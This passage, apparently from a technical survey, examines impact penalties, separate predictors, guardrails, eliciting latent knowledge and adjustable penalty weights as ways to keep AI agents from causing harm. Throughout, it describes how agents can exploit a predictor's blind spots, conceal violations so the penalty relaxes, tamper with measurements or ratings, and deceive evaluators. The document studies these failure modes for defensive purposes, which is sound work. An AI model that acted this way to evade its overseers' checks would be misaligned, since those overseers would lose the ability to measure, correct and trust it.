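For example, if r is 0.8 and both the gain in score and χ² are 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the formula no longer guarantees an improvement. The formula also applies only if the agent never visits a state that the reference policy never would, or takes an action in a state that the reference policy would never take there.

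For an impact penalty, the score would be reward minus predicted impact, and the true reward would subtract actual impact instead. A designer could estimate r by running the reference policy somewhere safe and measuring the impact of its actions.

The table shows the true reward Laidlaw and colleagues obtained in four simulated tasks. The constraint on actions uses KL divergence, the usual choice, and the constraint on states and actions uses χ² divergence.

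| Task | Reference policy | No constraint | Constraint on actions | Constraint on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

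Without a constraint, the agent did much worse than the reference policy in all four tasks. Constraining actions prevented most of the damage but produced almost no improvement in the insulin or pandemic tasks. Constraining states and actions did better in all four.

These figures are somewhat favourable, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the constraint strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer would not normally know which strength that is. Their method also uses another neural network to estimate how the agent's visits differ from the reference policy's, and that estimate could also be wrong.

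### What the remedies cost in task performance

An uncertainty margin mostly discourages unfamiliar actions, so how much it reduces performance depends on how much the agent can learn. Ma and colleagues tested CAP on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. It reached a return of 1,456 after 100,000 steps, while a standard method without a margin reached 1,437 after a million steps. But a large fixed margin stopped the robot from learning the task. SOOPER starts with the performance of its safe policy and improves as it gathers data. On the real car, its final reward was about twice the safe policy's.

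Quantilisation has a lasting drawback, because q stays the same however accurate the model becomes. The calculation below assumes a single decision and normally distributed scores. The last column shows how high r must be to guarantee a true gain, using the formula from Laidlaw and colleagues with χ² equal to 1/q − 1.

| q | Largest increase in the probability of a harm | Average gain in score (standard deviations) | Correlation needed |
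|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.67 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 3.37 | 0.994 |

An agent that picked the best of a million plans would gain 4.86 standard deviations in score. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 gets a little over half of that gain. Reducing q to 0.001 adds only 0.70 standard deviations, but raises the upper limit on the probability of harm tenfold.

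How much performance a constraint on states and actions sacrifices depends on whether the reference policy already comes close to good solutions. The agent achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward produced in the insulin task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Cohen and colleagues expect their proposal to allow performance somewhat above human level but not the best possible. It also requires people to be available when the agent asks for help.

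A designer can also combine a margin with quantilisation by ranking plans on reward minus the cautious penalty. The margin lowers a harmful plan's rank whenever at least one model predicts the damage. If all the models predict an impact of 0, a harmful plan may still reach the top 1%, but the agent is at most 100 times as likely to choose it as the reference policy is.

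## Having a separate system predict the impact

A designer can compute the penalty from a second model that the agent can't alter, instead of from the agent's own predictions. Another team might train this predictor on its own data, run it on its own computer and return only a score for each plan. The agent then gains nothing by tampering with its own world model, because the penalty no longer depends on it. But the agent still looks for the plan with the best score, so it can choose one whose impact the predictor underestimates.

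### Choosing among plans that another model scores

Suppose a robot has three ways to deliver a box, and λ is 1. One is to drag the box across a rug, which would gouge the soft wooden floor underneath.

| Plan | Reward | Real impact | Robot's own prediction | Separate predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the vase | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the short path past the vase | 8 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Drag the box across the rug | 9 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

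With accurate predictions, the plans would score 6, 3 and 3, so the robot would go round the vase. With its own predictions, they score 6, 7 and 3, so it takes the short path and breaks the vase by mistake. With the separate predictor, they score 6, 3 and 8, so it drags the box across the rug and gouges the floor. The robot's own model predicts this damage, but that prediction no longer affects its score.

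If the designer sets the penalty to the higher of the two predictions, the scores are 6, 3 and 3 again. The robot then can't get its penalty below the separate predictor's prediction by tampering with its own model. As with an ensemble, this works only because the two models are wrong about different plans.

The amount of search matters just as much when a separate system predicts the impact. Suppose the predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. An agent that submits a single harmful plan, chosen without consulting the predictor, has a 0.1% chance of approval. If it can submit 1,000 different harmful plans, and the predictor's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A designer can therefore get more protection by using the predictor to check a finished plan, with a limit on resubmissions, than by letting the agent consult it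 throughout the search. Hiding the predictor's code is not enough if the agent trains on penalised reward, because the agent learns from the penalties which harmful actions the predictor misses.

### Whose abilities the penalty measures

Who makes the predictions is a separate question from whose abilities the penalty protects. AUP measures the agent's own ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead measure the prospects of others who will use the environment after the agent. They start with a set of possible value functions. Each value function V gives the future reward that some other agent, or group of agents, can expect from a given state, and P(V) is its probability. If the agent starts in state s₀ and finishes in state s′, one version of their method adds this to its reward:

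γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀))

The number α₂ sets how much weight the agent gives to others. Because of the minimum, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than they were at the start, but gains nothing for leaving them better off.

The method doesn't settle who estimates these values. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent already has the probabilities and value functions, and they leave open how to obtain realistic ones. They mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources. A designer could therefore combine either choice of abilities with either choice of predictor:

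| Abilities measured | The agent estimates them | A separate system estimates them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | Tabular AUP | AUP with Q-values from a model that the agent can't change |
| Other people's | A penalty on others' losses, with values the agent infers from what it observes | The same penalty, with values from a survey or an outside model |

An error in the estimates can change the agent's behaviour, whether the agent or a separate system made the error. In one grid-world experiment, two agents needed the same key. The first agent lost 1 point by returning it, but this saved the second agent 90 points, so the first agent returned it if α₂, the weight on the second agent's points, was above 1/90. Suppose α₂ is 0.05. With the correct figure, returning the key is worth 0.05 × 90 = 4.5 to the first agent, which is more than the 1 point it loses. If the second agent's loss were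 estimated at 10, returning the key would be worth only 0.5, and the first agent would keep it.

Even when the values come from an outside source, the agent or another model still has to predict what a plan will do. A survey could establish how much the owner of a vase would mind losing it, but not whether the plan will break it.

### The Bayesian guardrail

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate predictor whose caution depends on the evidence. It considers several theories about the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which one. Averaging their predictions is dangerous if the correct theory is in the minority, while always using the most pessimistic prediction could block almost every action. The predictor therefore uses the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that are still plausible given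 the evidence.

The predictor gives each theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrive, which produces a posterior probability. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for the action that the agent proposes. Here are three theories about the robot's short path:

| Theory about the vase | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed to the table | 0.70 | 0 |
| Loose but heavy | 0.25 | 0.10 |
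| Loose and light | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Weighted by the posterior probabilities, the average probability of harm is 0.07. The guardrail instead ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if:

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it)

Its estimate is then the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. With α = 0.1, it drops the third theory, whose posterior of 0.05 is below 0.1 × 1, and the estimate is 0.10. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three theories and the estimate is 0.90. If the designer blocks any action with an estimate above 0.2, only the guardrail with α = 0.01 stops the robot.

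Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step. When it does, the highest probability of harm under any kept theory is at least the true probability. The same reasoning works for expected impact, so a designer could base an impact penalty on the highest expected impact under any kept theory. Each theory would also have to predict the baseline.

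Such a guarantee requires a lot of caution. The paper's experiment spread the prior evenly over 1,024 theories, so 95% confidence requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. Theories with almost no support can then block an action. Another result uses only the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm. It assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, which an agent that chooses its own actions doesn't provide. It also holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

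In the experiment, an agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown average rewards. If an option paid more than a set amount, it "exploded" and ended the episode, so reward conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost everything, so explosions and reward were both low. With α near 1, it rejected little and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. The experiment shows that α controls caution, but it does not show that the cautious rule is better than averaging.

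Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when it accepted actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. Twenty-five actions at that limit have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. To keep the total risk over 25 actions below 5%, a designer would need a limit of about 0.2% per action.

The proof assumes that the prior includes the true theory and that the predictor calculates the posteriors exactly. A real system would have to approximate them, probably with a neural network, and an agent could then look for actions on which the approximation is wrong. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem.

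They also consider a predictor that learns about harm from recorded data. "Harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" are different theories, but they fit the data equally well until someone interferes with the sensors. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories, so it can block the first attempt to interfere if interference counts as harm under the true theory.

### Scientist AI

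*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more general predictor called Scientist AI, which would explain and forecast events without pursuing goals. One use would be to check every action an agent proposes, so that the surrounding software could block or replace any action whose predicted risk is too high. According to the paper, more research is needed to establish whether this would guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals, and stronger guarantees would probably also require limits on the agent's design.

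A predictor with goals of its own might misreport a risk to bring about an outcome. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out two requirements for training that are meant to prevent this:

- *The training data separate facts from claims.* If a supplier's website calls a vase unbreakable, the data record only that the supplier wrote this. The predictor has to estimate separately whether it is true.
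- *Training is "consequence-invariant".* It never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone acts on it. Developers also can't choose between versions of the predictor by how well they performed in use.

The second requirement would be useful for any impact predictor. A developer who kept the version of the predictor that let the agent finish the most tasks would tend to keep one that underestimates impact.

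When the predictor serves as a guardrail, it compares the probability of harm if the system acts with the probability if the system does nothing, much as an impact penalty uses inaction as its baseline. The guardrail measures the difference in log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)] for a probability p. A rise from 1% to 5% adds about 1.65, and so does a rise from 50% to 84%. This makes the guardrail sensitive to small increases in the risk of rare disasters. An impact penalty meant to reflect expected damage should use the difference in probability instead, because the rise from 50% to 84% adds more than eight times as much expected damage as the rise from 1% to 5%.

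The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their predictions are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is 100, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in 10,000. The argument that both numbers should be small is theoretical. Serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, or very large ones, and consequence-invariant training doesn't reward either.

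This guarantee doesn't cover the example of the robot and the rug. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and they exclude the safety of agents built around the predictor. These are the main concerns for an impact penalty, because an agent can game the penalty with a single honest mistake if its search finds one. The guarantee also measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, which may not reveal every hazard.

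*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with different kinds of controls that are partly independent of it. For the robot, one might be a rule against dragging anything across the floor, whatever the predicted impact.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more basic objection. If a guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent it oversees, it isn't clear why anyone would use the untrusted agent. A possible answer is that checking a plan can take less computation than finding it. But the predictor still needs the facts that the check depends on.

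### When the agent knows more than the predictor

Suppose one rug in six has a soft floor underneath, and the separate predictor can't tell which. Dragging a box over a soft floor has an impact of 6, so the predictor correctly calculates an expected impact of 1 for every rug. The robot can feel which floors are soft. The box slides easily over a soft floor, so the robot earns 9 for dragging it there and only 5 for dragging it over a hard floor. Going round the rug still earns 6.

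| Floor under the rug | Score for dragging | Score for going round | Robot's choice | Real impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 9 − 1 = 8 | 6 | Drag | 6 |
| Hard | 5 − 1 = 4 | 6 | Go round | 0 |

The robot drags the box only when dragging it does damage. Each time, the predicted impact is 1 and the real impact is 6, even though the predictor made no mistake given the information it had. Testing the predictor on randomly picked rugs would find no error either.

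The predictor could correct for this by treating the robot's choice as evidence about the floor. If it had learned that the robot proposes dragging only over soft floors, it would predict an impact of 6. But it would need an accurate model of how the robot chooses, and a new agent might choose differently.

The designer could also give the predictor all the agent's observations, which helps if the predictor can interpret them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that sends its laser measurements to a human operator. The operator has the same data as the drone but can't interpret it, so the drone may know much more about the shape and distance of nearby objects.

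### Asking the agent what it expects

If the agent knows more, one option is to ask it how much damage its plan will do. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, explains why it is hard to train a system to answer such questions truthfully.

The report describes a hypothetical AI-controlled vault that protects a diamond. One model predicts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted videos would look good to them. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a picture of it. The video would look fine, even though the model that predicted it may contain the information that the diamond is gone.

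To get at this information, the designer trains a "reporter", which reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers for cases they understand. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A *direct translator* reports what the model predicts will happen to the diamond.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

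If the diamond is safe, the direct translator and the human simulator both answer yes when asked whether it is. If a thief has taken it and faked the video, the direct translator answers no, but the human simulator still answers yes. An impact penalty based on the human simulator's answers would miss any damage that people can't see.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for ways to obtain the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, and describes a counterexample to each main family of proposals. One family rewarded reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. But a human simulator could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among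 different stories that fit the video. Other proposals required similar internal states to produce similar answers. But a model might store its beliefs as sentences, and two sentences that differ only by the word "not" would be similar states that need opposite answers.

These counterexamples describe what could happen in the worst case, not what trained systems usually do. Friedl and colleagues made the problem precise with causal influence diagrams, the method that Everitt and colleagues used for reward tampering. They prove two results about training an AI on an evaluator's feedback:

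- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible under that feedback will report what the evaluator would believe.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce such an AI. This assumes that the training method has no preference among AIs that perform equally well.

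The second result means we can't be certain that an AI is honest, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the AI's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to non-agentic systems like Scientist AI. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution. Their predictor has to state the reasons for some predictions as sentences and give each a probability, but it might still hold beliefs it can't put into words.

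If the designer subtracts the agent's reported impact from its reward, training rewards low reports, so the reporter needs the same protection from the task objective as any other impact estimator. An honest report can also be wrong if the agent's beliefs are wrong. In the first example, the robot would honestly report an impact of 1 for the short path, when the real impact is 5.

A designer can partly test for a human simulator by installing a second camera and hiding its footage from the people who label the training data. If the reporter's answers match the first camera when the two cameras disagree, it is probably reporting what the labellers would believe. The test only works for damage that the second camera can detect.

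### Turner's argument against evaluators

In 2022, Turner, who had helped invent AUP, argued against having an agent search for plans that an evaluator will rate highly. Suppose the rating is an intelligent person's best guess at how many diamonds a plan will produce. An agent that maximises this guess can raise it with a plan that would produce more diamonds or with one that deceives the person, and the deceptive plan may get a higher rating than any honest plan. Making the agent pursue its objective more faithfully doesn't help, because the objective is the rating itself.

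Any impact penalty that an agent maximises against has this structure, including AUP. A separate predictor changes only who does the rating.

*Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* develops Turner's alternative, an agent that cares about the outcome directly. Such an agent uses its values to guide which plans it considers, but doesn't search for whatever would satisfy them most strongly, so the values don't need to withstand a search for their flaws. An agent that can think about its own reasoning would also avoid plans that exploit those flaws. For example, a robot that cared about the vase would have no reason to look for a plan that merely made it believe the vase was safe, because such a plan could leave the vase broken.

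Critics replied that this replaces one unsolved problem, that the agent may trick its evaluator, with another, that the agent's values may come out slightly wrong. Strong optimisation for slightly wrong values could be just as harmful. A designer would need to compare the two risks before favouring either approach, and would probably still want some form of evaluation to notice that the values were wrong.

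The number of plans an agent submits to a separate predictor can greatly understate how much search the predictor must be robust to. If training has taught the agent to generate high-scoring plans first, most of the search has already happened before it compares them. This is the reply to another defence of Turner's view, which is that a realistic agent considers only two or three plans and so has little chance to find an evaluator's mistakes.

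Some critics also doubted that designers can avoid evaluators. If there is no good behaviour to copy and no reliable reward to learn from, an agent has to plan with a learned model and choose by some learned measure of success. An impact penalty is often meant for this situation, since designers can't let a robot break things to learn how harmful that is. Even if a designer can't do without a predictor, Turner's argument is a reason to limit how strongly the agent optimises against it.

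## Correcting the penalty with measured outcomes

A designer can also adjust the penalty weight λ based on damage measured after the agent acts. As in primal-dual methods, the designer raises λ when damage exceeds a limit and lowers it otherwise. The agent still needs predictions to tell harmful plans from harmless ones, but the designer no longer has to know how inaccurate those predictions are.

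Suppose a model predicts half of the real impact of every plan. Doubling λ would correct the penalty exactly, and λ would keep rising until the measured damage fell to the limit.

### A price set from real episodes

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, trained teams of agents with a world model that predicts costs as well as rewards. In their method, CA-MAMBA, the agents do most of their learning in episodes that the model simulates, where they aim for a high value of:

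predicted reward − β × predicted cost

The price β does the same job as λ. After each real episode, CA-MAMBA adjusts it, with a minimum of zero:

new β = β + step size × (measured cost − cost limit)

SafeDreamer, by contrast, adjusts its penalty weight using the cost its model predicts when it trains its policy inside that model. CA-MAMBA also rescales its estimates of each action's extra reward and extra cost so that both have the same spread. A penalty weight of 1 therefore counts them equally, and an error that understates every cost by the same proportion has no effect on behaviour.

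Shmueli and Shperberg prove an exact formula for the gap between a policy's real and imagined cost over a fixed number of steps:

real cost − imagined cost = Σₜ γᵗ × [B_c(t) + γ × B_V(t)]

- B_c(t) is the error in the predicted cost of step t itself.
- B_V(t) is the error in predicting the next state, measured by its effect on the model's estimate of the remaining cost.

Both are averages over the situations that the real team encounters, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a robot nudges a vase, and γ is 1. The vase really has a 50% chance of ending up on the edge of the table, and a vase on the edge always falls at the next step, with a cost of 1. The model gives the vase a 10% chance of reaching the edge and predicts a cost of 0.8 if it does. The real cost averages 0.5 and the imagined cost is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the gap is 0.42. Misjudging where the vase will end up accounts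 for (0.5 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.32 of the gap, and misjudging the cost of a vase on the edge accounts for the other 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.10.

In principle, a designer could bound both kinds of error and keep the imagined cost below the real limit by a matching margin. Shmueli and Shperberg found this impractical. With their 14 simulated steps, an average error above 0.16 in the predicted probabilities makes the margin larger than any gap a model could produce, and they couldn't establish from their data that the error was below 0.16.

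Shmueli and Shperberg could still measure the gap between predicted and real cost. The model predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs. In a battle between two sides of eight soldiers in the computer game StarCraft, the predicted cost over 14 steps averaged 0.73 and the real cost 1.08, a shortfall of about a third. Errors in the predicted cost of individual steps were less than 1% of the real cost, so most of the gap probably came from errors in predicting how the battle would develop. They did not make the same comparison for a random policy, so the figures don't separate model exploitation from a general tendency to underestimate cost.

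### Lower costs, but missed limits

The StarCraft tests covered 24 configurations, each a battle paired with a limit on the number of units the team could lose. Shmueli and Shperberg compared CA-MAMBA with two methods that learn without a world model, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. After 100,000 interactions with the game, CA-MAMBA lost fewer units on average than both in 23 configurations and had a higher win rate in 22. MAPPO-Lagrangian typically needed about 20 times as many interactions to match it on both measures. With 50 times as many, MAPPO-Lagrangian did better on both in 18 configurations, so CA-MAMBA's advantage was mainly faster learning.

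No method met a limit of zero casualties after 100,000 interactions, and CA-MAMBA met only five of the 12 higher limits. To find out why, Shmueli and Shperberg tried several ways of setting the price in the eight-soldier battle with a limit of zero:

| How the price is set | Final price | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Adjusted using imagined cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 95% |
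| Adjusted using measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

The cost predictions were too low but still useful, since weighting them equally with reward cut the cost by two thirds. The penalty weight was higher when it was set from measured cost than from predicted cost, as the theory suggests. But the difference in the resulting costs is weak evidence, because it is about as large as the variation between runs and each average covers only three runs.

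The adjusted penalty weight did worse than a fixed weight of 1 because it rose too slowly. Even if the team lost all eight soldiers in every battle, the weight would take about 3,125 battles to reach 1. Raising it much faster is also risky, because at a weight of 5 the agents learned to avoid combat until time ran out, and the rules then counted every survivor as a loss. The SafeLife agent similarly stopped moving at high penalty weights.

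### When a higher price changes nothing

If the price levels off, the average measured cost over many episodes must meet the limit, because any lasting excess would push the price up. But the price may never level off. Shmueli and Shperberg give an example with two actions and a cost limit of zero:

| Action | Reward | Real cost | Predicted cost | Predicted score at any price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
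| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the agent chooses the harmful action, the designer's instruments measure an impact of 1, and the penalty weight increases. The predicted scores stay the same because the weight multiplies a predicted impact of zero. The agent therefore repeats the harmful action, and the weight rises without limit.

A tiny predicted cost is only slightly better. Suppose the harmful action has a predicted cost of 0.01 under an ordinary penalty, without CA-MAMBA's rescaling. The agent prefers the safe action only once the penalty weight exceeds 100. If the weight starts at zero and rises by 0.1 after each violation, that takes about 1,000 violations.

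Designers therefore need to use the measured damage to correct the predictions as well as their weight. CA-MAMBA trains its cost predictor on real episodes, so the predictor could learn to predict recurring harm, though perhaps slowly if the harm is rare. A designer who freezes the estimator, as in the SafeLife version of AUP, would need to retrain it separately on damage data that the agent can't select or alter.

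### Calibrated Collective Oversight

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), which replaces AUP's auxiliary Q-values with scores from outside evaluators. An evaluator can be anything that assigns a number to an action, such as a small language model that looks for dishonesty. The agent compares each action a with a cautious fallback action a₀ and picks the one with the highest:

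U(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

U is the agent's own score for the action, and qᵢ is the score from evaluator i. If two evaluators score the fallback 9 and 8 and score a plan 6 and 8, the plan's penalty is 3λ. The evaluators don't have to agree on what the agent should do, but at least one has to score a harmful plan differently from the fallback.

After each action, CCO observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

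new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the average loss the designer will accept and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A safe step lowers λ by 0.005, so 19 safe steps cancel one violation, a rate of one violation in 20 steps.

Let λ_safe be a weight at which the agent always chooses the fallback. If λ starts at λ₀, no higher than λ_safe + η, then after n steps:

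average loss ≤ α + [(λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1] / n

Once λ reaches λ_safe, the agent takes the fallback, the loss is zero and λ stops rising, so λ can never exceed λ_safe + η. Since every unit of loss above the target adds η to λ, the total excess is limited too. The proof assumes nothing about how situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them. With λ_safe = 1, λ₀ = 0, η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the average loss is at most 16% after 100 steps and 6.1% after 1,000.

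The guarantee has three conditions:

- The agent has a fallback action with zero loss in every situation.
- The designer can observe the loss.
- Every action other than the fallback has a penalty above zero.

The last condition rules out Shmueli and Shperberg's example. A very small penalty still makes the guarantee weak, because λ_safe can be very large. Suppose a harmful plan scores 5 points more than the fallback. If its unweighted penalty is 0.5, the agent needs a λ of 10 to reject it, which takes about 106 violations in a row when λ starts at zero. If the penalty is 0.01, the agent needs a λ of 500, which takes more than 5,000.

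Over a long safe period, the basic rule can also push the penalty weight λ below zero, which rewards the agent for departing from the fallback. If λ starts at zero, 1,000 safe steps would lower it to −5, and it would take 53 violations to raise it back to zero. Setting a minimum of zero prevents this and leaves the guarantee intact.

### Ethical violations in text games

The paper tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the agent's options, and five evaluators based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, each judged one aspect of ethics, such as harm or honesty. The loss counted violations beyond those in the least harmful option available. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps per game:

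| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| CCO, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| CCO, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| CCO, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violation rates stayed near or below the targets. The loss in performance depended on the game. With a 15% target, the agent earned about as much reward as an unpenalised agent in one game and about a fifth less in the other.

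Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 labelled the violations behind these figures, even though the benchmark comes with human annotations. The fallback was the option with the fewest labelled violations, so its 0% rate follows from how it was chosen. The experiment shows that CCO can control the rate of labelled violations, but any harm Sonnet failed to label would be missing from both the loss and the reported results.

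A grid-world experiment compared CCO with ordinary AUP, using auxiliary Q-values as the evaluators' scores. The agent crossed land where animals were common in summer and rare in winter. At almost the same violation rate, about 22.5%, CCO earned a reward of 70 and AUP with a fixed λ earned 62. In sample journeys, CCO did less harm than AUP in summer but more in winter, because the rule relaxed when violations became rare. The paper also reports violation rates close to its targets on a coding benchmark.

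### Harm that measurement misses

Adjusting λ after a violation can't undo it, and an agent can far exceed its limit before the adjustment works. When CA-MAMBA was trained on a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit, its average cost was 83 after 800,000 interactions, against a limit of 25, and fell back to 17 only by one million. Such violations were acceptable when a simulated robot went too fast, but they would not be if they caused irreversible damage.

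With any target above zero, CCO lowers λ after every safe step, so it tends to keep relaxing the penalty until the agent does harm again. If a designer set the target α to zero, λ would never fall. In the example with λ_safe = 1, the total loss could then never exceed 11, however long the agent ran. That limit might be tolerable if each unit of loss were a broken vase, but not if it were a disaster. The CCO paper describes the method as poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and recommends also monitoring individual actions.

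Delayed damage weakens the guarantee. If every loss becomes visible within D steps, the limit on the average loss over n steps rises by D/n. A delay of 50 steps adds 50 percentage points after 100 steps but only 0.5 after 10,000. Damage that takes years to appear may show up after the agent has finished its work, when it is too late to adjust the penalty.

Missing observations cause a lasting error. If a detector misses half of all violations at random, CCO will keep the *detected* rate at 5% while the real rate settles at up to 10%. Random errors that average out are less serious. For example, a designer who can't inspect every action could inspect a random tenth and multiply each loss found by ten. According to the paper's formula for noisy measurements, with 95% probability this adds no more than about 12 percentage points to the limit after 10,000 steps, and 1.2 after a million. This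 method works only if the agent can't predict which actions the designer will inspect.

Nobody can observe the baseline once the agent has acted, so the loss would probably have to cover specified harms, such as broken vases, or come from controlled tests that run both alternatives. Unspecified harms would then have no effect on λ.

### Tampering with the measurements

If an agent hides its violations, the damage goes unrecorded and λ falls as if the agent had behaved well. With the settings above, 200 concealed violations would lower λ by 1, whereas 200 recorded ones would raise it by 19.

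Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied a version of this problem in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, in which an AI manipulates several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good. One of the four sets of text examples they built turns the diamond vault from the report on eliciting latent knowledge into short Python programs, where a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that contains a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one program, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while the protector has altered the vault so that the other two checks also pass.

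A detector has to distinguish such programs from ones where the diamond is really there. It is trained on a *trusted* set of simple cases in which the measurements are always right, and an *untrusted* set in which some are wrong but nobody has marked which. For an impact penalty, the trusted set might be simple robot tasks that people can check completely.

Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none reached the best possible performance. They wrote or generated the tampering themselves rather than training an AI to tamper, so the results don't show how well a detector would catch an agent that searches for ways to evade it. Success on the trusted set also isn't enough to show that a detector will recognise tampering elsewhere, because Friedl and colleagues later found that correct feedback in training doesn't guarantee honest reports.

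### Asking about one action while taking another

*Decoupled approval* is meant to remove the incentive to tamper rather than detect the result of tampering. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that learn from a person's ratings of their actions. Normally, an agent learns from the rating of the action it just took, so an action that corrupts the rating can earn a high score. With decoupled approval, the agent independently picks two actions from its policy, carries out one, and learns only from the person's rating of the other.

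Suppose a robot can tidy the room, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a button that adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step, which deserves 0. The robot currently chooses each half the time:

| Action rated | Deserved rating | Average rating, ordinary learning | Average rating, decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the room | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Under ordinary learning, pressing the button is rated 9 higher than tidying. Under decoupled approval, the robot presses the button half the time whichever action it asks about, so both ratings rise by 5 on average and tidying stays ahead by 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that decoupled approval works whenever tampering adds the same amount to every rating. In a simulated 3D environment, agents trained with ordinary learning algorithms tampered with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided tampering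 and still performed well on the task.

The proof doesn't cover tampering that favours particular answers. If the robot could persuade the person to give 10 to button-pressing and leave the rating for tidying unchanged, button-pressing would average 5 and tidying 1. Uesato and colleagues note that learning is impossible if corruption can take any form. Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested a different approach, data screening, which doesn't need separate ratings but does need initial data free of exploits.

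Decoupled approval also gives up some of the benefit of measuring outcomes. The person has to predict the consequences of the action they rate, because the agent may never carry it out. Uesato and colleagues assume that the person knows the environment well enough to predict these accurately, and their experiments used artificial ratings that met this assumption. For an impact penalty, decoupled approval would therefore replace the agent's predictions of damage with a person's.

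### The remedies compared

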